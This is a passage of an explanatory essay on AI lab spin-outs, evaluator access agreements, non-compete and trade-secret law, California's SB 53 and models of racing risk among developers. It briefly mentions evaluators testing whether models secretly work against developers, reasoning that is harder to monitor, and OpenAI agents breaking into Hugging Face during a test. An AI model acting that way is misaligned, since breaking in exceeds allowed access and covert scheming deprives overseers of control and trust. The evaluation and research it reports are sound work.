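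Anthropic relaxed these terms in October. It gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't make all the evidence about its safety work public, so it wants outsiders to examine it and publish their conclusions. Groups at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need its permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

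OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with four organisations. One was METR, which the dismissed researchers had feared OpenAI would stop working with. The table compares what each evaluator does at the two labs.

| Evaluator and lab | Scale | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Publishes without prior approval |
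| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Can say publicly how OpenAI's limits affected its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Works on site and reports to OpenAI and the public |
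| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of researchers | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but these agreements offer less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

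Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it may disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. That gives readers a useful warning, though they still won't learn what the employee said. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's promise.

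Even under its more generous terms, Anthropic tells employees not to share model architectures with METR because of the risk of leaks. That is a reasonable commercial concern, since an evaluator that works with several labs could spread their capability secrets as well as their safety practice. But architectures can also matter for safety. The dismissed OpenAI researchers were worried about a new one that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

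### Who pays, and who hires whom

Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. An evaluator that depends on a lab for income has a similar conflict of interest, because it may lose the contract after a harsh report. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, warned in an Associated Press article on KSL's website that both internal teams and hired outsiders can come under undue pressure. A nonprofit funded by donations avoids this conflict with the lab, but it would need a great deal of money to match what a frontier lab pays.

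Labs can recruit the people who might otherwise assess them. Balesni and Korbak both joined OpenAI from organisations that test models. Their moves may have helped OpenAI replace some of the people it lost in 2024, but those organisations then had to replace them. Nonprofits can also lose senior staff to each other. METR has since hired Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist.

A lab could also buy an evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal. A sale would have given OpenAI more experts on the inner workings of models, and other labs might have lost access to them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods in its rules for assessors. If the cool-off periods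 keep assessors from joining OpenAI for a while after they finish, they reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer. They may also make the job harder to fill, because some people join evaluators hoping that a lab will hire them later.

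## How law and secrecy shape what moves

The cool-off periods in OpenAI's rules for assessors resemble non-competes, which are much older and can also stop departing staff from founding a rival. Employers in many American states can enforce a non-compete if a court finds its terms reasonable, but those in California can't, and some scholars think this is why Silicon Valley produced so many spin-outs.

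### Non-competes and Silicon Valley

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids nearly every contract that restrains someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business". A researcher can therefore leave a San Francisco lab and start a competitor immediately. Her employer can't avoid the rule by writing another state's law into her contract, because California's courts rejected that tactic in 1971.

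Saxenian credited Silicon Valley's success to the openness of its firms. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that the law made this openness possible. Each firm would like to hire its rivals' engineers and keep its own, so an open culture won't last long if firms can sue engineers who leave for a rival. Firms on Route 128 could do so, but firms in Silicon Valley could not. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2002) similarly noted that job-hopping may help the region while hurting the firm that loses an engineer.

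Gilson also traced the Californian rule to hasty lawmaking in the nineteenth century and called it a historical accident. This helps his case, because legislators did not pass the rule to please an existing technology industry. But the rule was many decades old when Shockley arrived in Mountain View, so it can't explain by itself why the region began to grow rapidly when it did.

Michigan passed a similar law in 1905, banning non-competes while Detroit's car industry was growing very fast. Some 500 firms had entered the industry by 1915. But Ransom Olds left his previous company to found Reo the year before the ban, so at least one important spin-out didn't need it.

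### Tests of Gilson's argument

Michigan later provided the best test, also by accident. When it replaced its antitrust laws in March 1985, it also repealed their ban on non-competes. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) report that more than 20 pages of legislative analysis of the new law never mentioned non-competes, and that a Michigan labour lawyer told them the change came "out of the blue". Non-compete agreements suddenly became enforceable, though neither employers nor their engineers had asked for this.

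The economists used patents to track when inventors changed employers, and compared Michigan with other states that did not enforce non-competes. If M is the rate of job changes in Michigan and C is the rate in the comparison states, the estimated effect is

(M<sub>after</sub> − M<sub>before</sub>) − (C<sub>after</sub> − C<sub>before</sub>).

Suppose the share of inventors who change jobs each year falls from 10% to 8% in Michigan and rises from 10% to 11% in other states. The new law's effect is then −2 − 1 = −3 percentage points, because without the law Michigan's share would presumably have risen by 1 point too.

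Marx and his colleagues found that enforcing non-competes reduced inventors' mobility, even after allowing for changes in the car industry. The drop was largest among inventors whose skills were specific to their firm and those who specialised in a narrow technical field. A C++ programmer can take her skills to a bank, but a speech-recognition scientist gets most of her offers from her employer's competitors, which a non-compete rules out. Someone who knows how to train very large language models is in the same position as the speech-recognition scientist.

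An inventor who joins a firm that never patents appears in patent records not to have moved, so the study may overstate the effect if non-competes pushed people into such firms. There is some sign that they did. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) used the same change of law and found that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industry, and that those who switched earned less, presumably because their old skills were less useful.

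Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) used monthly survey data from the 20 largest metropolitan areas and found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters in other states. The rate was similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that the cause was something about the state, such as its law, and not only Silicon Valley's culture. But outside the computer industry, Californians did not change jobs more often than workers elsewhere, although the same law covers them. The economists warned that they had no direct evidence that the law was responsible. The Cato Institute's *Should Noncompetes Be Enforced* reports that a Californian computer worker is 56% more likely than the average Californian to change jobs in a given month, but this is even weaker evidence about the law's effect, because the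 same law covers both groups.

Neither study counts new firms, but *Noncompete Covenants* (Samila and Sorenson, 2011) does, using data on American metropolitan areas from 1993 to 2002. More venture capital led to more new firms, patents and jobs, and the effect was significantly stronger in states that restricted non-competes. Venture capital may flow to places where founders were about to start companies anyway, so the study used the returns on investors' endowments to isolate changes in the supply of capital that local opportunities had not caused. Marx and colleagues describe an earlier study of biotechnology with a similar result. After a local firm went public or was sold, more new biotech firms appeared in regions where employers could not enforce non-competes.

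Together these studies make it likely that Gilson was right about the direction of the effect. They don't show that the law created Silicon Valley, and none of them covers AI labs. Samila and Sorenson's result is probably the most useful for AI, because it suggests that money and freedom to leave an employer increase each other's effect. The Bay Area currently has a lot of both.

### Britain and the federal rules

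DeepMind's researchers in London have less freedom to join competitors. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain and kept paying them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, publicly urged researchers not to sign them. An English court will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable to protect it. The British government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but didn't legislate for it, and in November 2025 a new government consulted on options ranging from a limit to a complete ban.

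Yet DeepMind has produced more founders of new labs than any other frontier lab, at least by Radical Ventures' count. Some of them worked in California, and Google may not have enforced its terms against others. A one-year non-compete also only delays a founder, and how far it sets her back depends on her funding. In the earlier example, a spin-out with $1 billion could train a dangerous model at once, so the non-compete would set it back by a year. A spin-out with $100 million had to wait 22 months for training to get cheaper. Its founder could sit out the non-compete during the first 12 months of that wait and lose little, except that her knowledge would be less current.

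The United States nearly adopted California's rule against non-competes nationwide. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule banning almost all non-competes, but a Texas court blocked it in August, two weeks before it would have taken effect. The FTC's new leadership dropped the appeals. It removed the rule from the federal code on 12 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *FTC Revisiting Negative Option Rule And Withdrawing CARS And Non-Compete Rules*. Becker’s ASC's *The rise and fall of the FTC’s noncompete ban* reports that the FTC's chairman considers a general ban unlawful and tells people who want one to ask Congress. State law therefore still determines whether non-competes are enforceable.

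The FTC still acts against individual employers over noncompete agreements. Its first such case since abandoning its ban on them ended in an order that freed nearly 1,800 employees of a pet cremation company from theirs. The National Law Review's *FTC Finalizes Consent Order Requiring Employer to End Blanket Noncompete Agreements* explains that the order excludes directors, officers and senior employees who hold shares in the company. This approach may do little for AI researchers, since senior ones usually hold shares in their labs.

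### Trade secrets

A California lab can sue a departing researcher for taking its secrets, even though it can't stop her from leaving. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A court can order her to return files or stop using a secret method, but it can't forbid her to take a job merely because of what she knows.

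The law treats memorised information much like files. A learning-rate schedule can be a secret whether a researcher has memorised it or saved it on a memory stick, and so can the knowledge that a method failed. But taking a secret on a memory stick is far easier to prove. In the earlier example, a recruit saved her new lab $6 million by remembering that six of ten promising methods didn't work. She needs only to keep quiet when nobody proposes those six and sound unenthusiastic when somebody does, neither of which would appear in a log.

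The known AI cases accordingly concern files. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok models, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that Li copied confidential documents to a personal system, renamed and compressed the files, deleted his browser history, and later admitted in writing that he had taken them, according to the San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025). xAI said the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work, though as the plaintiff it has an incentive to estimate high.

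A judge issued a temporary restraining order against Li in September 2025. By then he also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The lawyer Sarah Tishler, quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v OpenAI Lawsuit*, pointed out that anything Li says in the civil case could help prosecutors, but if he stays silent, xAI could ask the court to hold that against him. No court has announced a finding that he stole anything.

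xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because the company, in her words, "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she said it pointed instead to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about Li. On 15 June Lin dismissed that too, this time for good. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

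Judge Lin's reasoning matters more for other labs than the outcome of the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her view that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. Other courts don't have to follow a single trial judge, and a lab that asked for a rival's source code would be in a different position. Still, an interviewer can apparently ask a candidate what she worked on and how it went, and much tacit knowledge would come up that way anyway.

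Criminal law reaches further, as the case of Linwei Ding shows. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Over roughly a year, he moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, including details of the hardware and software Google uses to train large models. During this time, a young Chinese company offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023, while still employed at Google, he founded a spin-out of sorts in China, called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identification card to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China.

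In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty* called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage counts in August but let the trade-secret counts stand. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

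Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, and Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria called the thefts "systematic" and "brazen" and sentenced him to a year minus one day in prison. The sentence also includes two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

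These cases barely affect ordinary spin-outs. In California, a founder who takes no files, recruits only after resigning, and relies on memory faces little risk under trade-secret law, even if what she remembers is more valuable than Ding's 500 files.

### Compartments, delays and retention pay

Because the law protects them so little, labs try to limit what employees know when they leave. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had started to restrict knowledge of its most important projects to approved staff. While the company was developing its o1 model, those staff had to check that a colleague was also approved before discussing it in the office. These restrictions reduce what each person can take to another employer. They also stop safety researchers outside the group from noticing that a new model needs a test nobody has planned.

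Labs also delay publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Six months is a long delay in this field, because open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months.

Retention pay makes leaving expensive. Suppose a researcher is granted $8 million in shares, paid out equally over four years. If she resigns after one year, she gives up $6 million. Meta can pay her that much to join, and a well-funded startup can offer shares that might one day be worth more, but a nonprofit evaluator can do neither. Retention pay therefore does little to stop movement among the richest labs, but it may well stop a safety researcher from joining an organisation that would use her skills at several labs at once.

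The pay also has to stay locked up. xAI let Li sell about $7 million of his shares in the summer of 2025, and it claims he copied its documents the day the last of the money became available. He resigned three days later.

### When labs publish less

Well before the recent embargoes, researchers were writing fewer papers after joining companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share of them working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%, while its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%.

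To find out whether the move itself changed what people produced, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for companies with researchers who moved from one university to another. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so the comparison removes some of the difference between restless people and settled ones. In simplified form, they estimated

output<sub>it</sub> = person<sub>i</sub> + field, age and year<sub>it</sub> + Σ<sub>τ</sub> β<sub>τ</sub> + error,

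where β<sub>τ</sub> applies only to people who joined a company and measures how far their output had diverged τ years after the move. For counts of papers and patents, a coefficient β means a change of e<sup>β</sup> − 1. After three years β was −1.04 for papers, a fall of about 65%, and 1.84 for patents, a rise of about 530%.

The second figure sounds larger than it is, because few academics patent anything. In a given year, the movers were 30 percentage points less likely to publish a paper and only 6 points more likely to obtain a patent, so patenting did not make up for most of the drop in publishing. The researchers may have worked on products, kept their results secret or found less worth reporting, but the data don't show which.

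A patent also makes an invention public, though others can't use it freely. The study covers moves from universities to companies between 2004 and 2018, before the labs became as guarded as they are now, and doesn't cover moves between labs. It is good evidence that industry researchers publish less, but only weak evidence of how much a frontier lab hides. Most of the increase in young academics' departures after 2017 also came from moves to large companies at least 20 years old, not to startups.

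If labs publish less, staff movement should matter more as a share of what spreads, even though less spreads in total. Suppose a lab makes 100 useful discoveries a year and publishes a share q of them. A researcher who leaves for a rival knows a share k of the rest. The rival learns a share

q + (1 − q)k

of everything the lab discovered.

| Lab's policy | Rival reads | Rival learns from the recruit | Total | Recruit's part of the total |
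|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes 60%, and she knows a fifth of the rest | 60 | 8 | 68 | 12% |
| Publishes 20%, and she knows a fifth of the rest | 20 | 16 | 36 | 44% |
| Publishes 20%, and compartments limit her to a twentieth | 20 | 4 | 24 | 17% |

When the lab cuts publication from 60% to 20%, the recruit becomes twice as valuable, so a rival should be willing to pay more for her. This may be one reason for the very large recent offers. If the lab also strictly compartmentalizes its work, she becomes less valuable than she was before the cut. The table assumes that a recruit remembers and explains everything she knew, and it leaves out what rivals discover for themselves or learn from an open model.

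A spin-out differs from a single recruit because founders often leave as a group. Five people from five different compartments can put together much of the information the compartments were meant to keep separate. Thinking Machines, which took about 20 people from OpenAI, could have done this better than any lab that hired one or two.

### Which rules stop warnings

These rules affect capability and safety knowledge differently. A training method that rivals haven't discovered is a trade secret, and its owner loses money if it gets out. A lab loses little when a competitor copies its tests for dangerous capabilities, and it may gain if the competitor's models then cause less trouble for the whole industry. So labs often publish their safety methods, and the law doesn't stop them.

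When a lab applies those methods to its own model, however, it would rather keep private any result that embarrasses the company or shows attackers how to exploit the model. The Financial Times reported claims from current and former DeepMind staff that the company had held back a paper on the weaknesses of a rival's chatbot, in case it looked like an attack on the rival, and had resisted research that showed its own Gemini models in a bad light. A person close to DeepMind disputed part of this and said that the company didn't block papers on security flaws. A researcher who leaves could openly take a safety method to her next employer, but confidentiality terms could stop her from explaining which failure made it necessary.

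OpenAI's former exit agreements went further. Vox revealed in May 2024 that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or mention the agreement, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from them.

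A promise of this kind restricts almost nothing except warnings. A researcher bound by it could still join a competitor in California and use everything she knows to build a more capable model, but she could not tell a journalist that her old lab skipped its tests.

Existing whistleblower laws help mainly when a company has broken the law. California already protected employees who report what they reasonably believe is a legal violation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets someone disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation. Until recently, very few of the dangerous things an AI lab might do were illegal, so a researcher could correctly report a danger and still have no protection.

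California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, partly closed this gap in January 2026. It bars the developers it covers from punishing employees who tell the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to keep them silent. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so Jacob Coxon, who researched model training at Anthropic, might not have qualified. His resignation mattered because he went to the press, which the law also doesn't protect.

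The first dispute to reach a court may concern events that predate the new law. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026. He says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety while it developed Grok, and that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present on safety to its leaders. His suit followed a worldwide outcry over people using Grok to undress others in pictures, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). That harm is serious but hardly the kind of catastrophe SB 53 describes, so an employee who reported it today would probably have to rely on older laws.

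### Safety laws that apply by size

SB 53 also made some promises from voluntary safety frameworks compulsory, but only for some companies. It defines a *frontier developer* as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

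| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic information with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing covered whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Tell the state about risks from models used internally | No | Yes |
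| Give employees an anonymous way to report dangers | No | Yes |

As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two figures. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 had no revenue test and would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

Changing the threshold from spending to revenue made a large difference to spin-outs. Anthropic is far above both thresholds, and so is xAI when its sister businesses' revenue is counted. SSI sells nothing, so it is below the revenue threshold however much it spends. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop are too young to have had $500 million in revenue in an earlier year, and Thinking Machines and Reflection are almost certainly below the threshold too. Mistral and Cohere have customers, but their reported 2025 sales were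 also under $500 million. Google's revenue probably doesn't count toward Discovery Loop's, because Google has only a minority stake and an affiliate has to control the developer or share a controlling owner with it.

Many of these companies could afford to cross the compute threshold. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Reflection pays slightly more than that every month. A company like Elorian, with $55 million in total, has too little money to reach the threshold at that price.

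Supporters of the exemption argue that the fixed costs of following rules burden the smallest firms most. Suppose it costs $3 million a year to write a framework, run the assessments and pay the lawyers. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company at the threshold, and more than 5% of everything Elorian has raised. Strict rules could therefore protect the large labs from competition. Most small labs are also well behind the frontier, so their models add little to what the leaders have already released.

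But the compute threshold already protects companies like Elorian. The revenue test adds protection only for labs that can pay for a $140 million training run, and $3 million is about 2% of the price of that run. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether an ordinary business can afford to comply, but a poor one for neolabs, which run on investors' money, often for years.

SSI, with its $8 billion, is the clearest example. Even if it has crossed the compute threshold, it has no new model to publish information about, and it doesn't have to publish a framework or tell California about the risks of models it uses internally. It would have to report a critical safety incident, and it could not punish a covered employee who warned the authorities. But SSI has around 50 employees, and few of them may have jobs that fit the law's definition, so this protection is unlikely to produce many warnings.

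A fixed compute threshold will also capture different models over time. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given result every nine months, a capability that takes 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take 10<sup>26</sup> in 27 months, and a lab could then reach it without becoming a frontier developer. But budgets are also growing, so more companies will cross the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the legislature should change the definitions. The department could suggest New York's original test, which would cover labs based on their training spending, even if they have nothing to sell.

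## What more developers do to overall risk

A new developer can change overall risk in two ways. It may cause a disaster itself, and it may make other developers more or less careful. The first effect is easier to calculate. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6% a year with five developers and 45.5% with 30. The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the figure for any real developer. To keep the overall chance at 9.6% with 30 developers, each developer's chance would have to fall to about 0.34%, so each would have to be about six times as safe. Copying the older labs' safety practice wouldn't be enough, because the older labs would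 also have to improve.

### Unequal and connected risks

The formula gives a startup with a dozen employees the same risk as OpenAI, although most spin-outs can't afford to build a dangerous model. Suppose five leading labs each have a 2% risk and 25 smaller ones each have a 0.02% risk. The total risk is 10.1%, of which the smaller labs contribute less than half a percentage point. If two of the smaller labs reach the frontier and their risk rises to 2% each, the total becomes 13.6%. Overall risk therefore depends far more on how many labs reach the frontier than on how many are founded.

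Labs' failures also aren't independent, because researchers take the same methods from lab to lab and may take the same flaws with them. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in a common training method causes a disaster at every lab, and each lab has another 1% risk of its own. Each lab's total risk is then about 2%. With 30 labs, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 26.8%, compared with 45.5% if each lab had an independent 2% risk. But the chance that all 30 fail in the same year rises from practically zero to 1%, and then no lab would have a trustworthy model to help with the damage.

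### How racing changes each lab's risk

The calculation so far assumes that existing labs don't react when a new one enters. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how they might. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team can easily win by cutting safety if μ is small, but capability mostly decides the race if μ is large.

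Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and then the cut only adds ε to its chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

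Armstrong and his colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give at an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 6 | 5 teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

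More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Teams are always safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes more risk the closer the second team is.

A researcher who changes labs can tell her new lab how far along her old one is, and her know-how may narrow the gap between them. In the model with five teams, making each team's capability public rather than private raises the risk from 0.5% to 18.7% when skill largely decides the race (μ = 6), but lowers it slightly when risk-taking matters more (μ = 1).

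The model fits the spin-outs only partly. It draws every team's capability from the same range, but most new labs start far behind. A lab with no chance of winning puts little pressure on the leaders, so the number of teams, n, should include only serious contenders. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any lab had won the race.

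Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, allows for danger during the race. His labs start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and are racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but a lab that gets there sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger, by at least

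Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much a head start helps a lab win the prize. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term also grows with N because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. With three labs, the threshold is 8.3% a month, but it would be 0.25% a month under a common rule that set the same pace for all of them.

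| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan took the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model to it. When he assumes 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. How the risk changes with each added lab is more informative than the percentages themselves. A third lab adds 22 points of risk, a fourth adds six, and a fifth adds nothing because the labs are already doing as much capability research as the model allows. If these proportions are roughly right, one more serious contender adds the most risk when there are few others.

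Gan's main calculation assumes that extra labs add danger only by making the industry go faster, so the whole increase in risk comes from racing. The simple formula instead counts every new source of danger and ignores racing. When Gan lets each lab add its own danger, total risk still rises with each additional lab, up to five, though each lab may race less hard.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Job-hopping spreads secrets too, but a recruit brings only part of what her old lab knows, and she brings it late, so the lab that discovers something still gets a head start. Her move is more likely to bring rivals close together without removing the prize for being first, and in Armstrong's model that situation makes the leader take risks.

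*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from human participants. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate money, but it built up a private risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe play, and participants' general willingness to take risks could not explain it alone. New labs start behind, so they may feel this pressure more than most. But the participants did not endanger anyone else, and an experiment with pairs can't show what a third competitor would do.

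### When one developer can decide for everyone

A single developer can make some decisions for everyone. If 29 labs consider a model too dangerous to release as open weights and one lab releases a similar model, everyone has access to it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse choices like this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They assume that several people all care about the common good and can each take an action that affects the others. If each relies on her own judgement, someone will act more often than is best, because the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for the whole group. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

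For example, suppose releasing a model would be harmful, with a value of −1. Each developer independently estimates this value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if the estimate is positive. A single developer would wrongly release it 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one releases it is 58%, and with 30 it is 99%.

Bostrom and his colleagues propose a principle of conformity to discourage people from acting alone in such cases. Labs already have something like it, because a researcher who wants to release a model has to persuade her colleagues. She can escape that check by founding a company, as Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas did when Google wouldn't release their chatbot. In Klepper and Thompson's account, founders are often people who valued an idea more highly than their managers did. If so, spin-outs give the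 people most likely to be too optimistic the power to act.

The unilateralist's curse is probably weaker in AI than in the example. Former colleagues have seen much of the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, so 30 developers don't form 30 independent opinions. Few of them could build a model whose release would matter. But real developers also want to make money, which gives them a reason to release a model even if they judge the danger correctly.

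Acting alone can also be the right thing to do, such as when a researcher breaks with her colleagues to warn the public about a dangerous model. A critic points out in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history doesn't support their principle.

### Why more developers might reduce risk

A new lab could make the others safer, and Dario Amodei gives this as a reason for founding Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes and match its practices to attract staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. He claims that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

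A new lab could offset the risk it adds by making the existing labs somewhat safer. If five labs each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, adding a sixth with the same risk raises the overall chance from 9.6% to 11.4%. The newcomer cancels that increase if it gets the other five to cut their risk by a fifth, to 1.6%. If its own risk is only 1%, a cut of a tenth is enough. But if the newcomer's risk is 2% and its arrival makes the others hurry, raising their risk to 2.5% each, the total rises to 13.7%.

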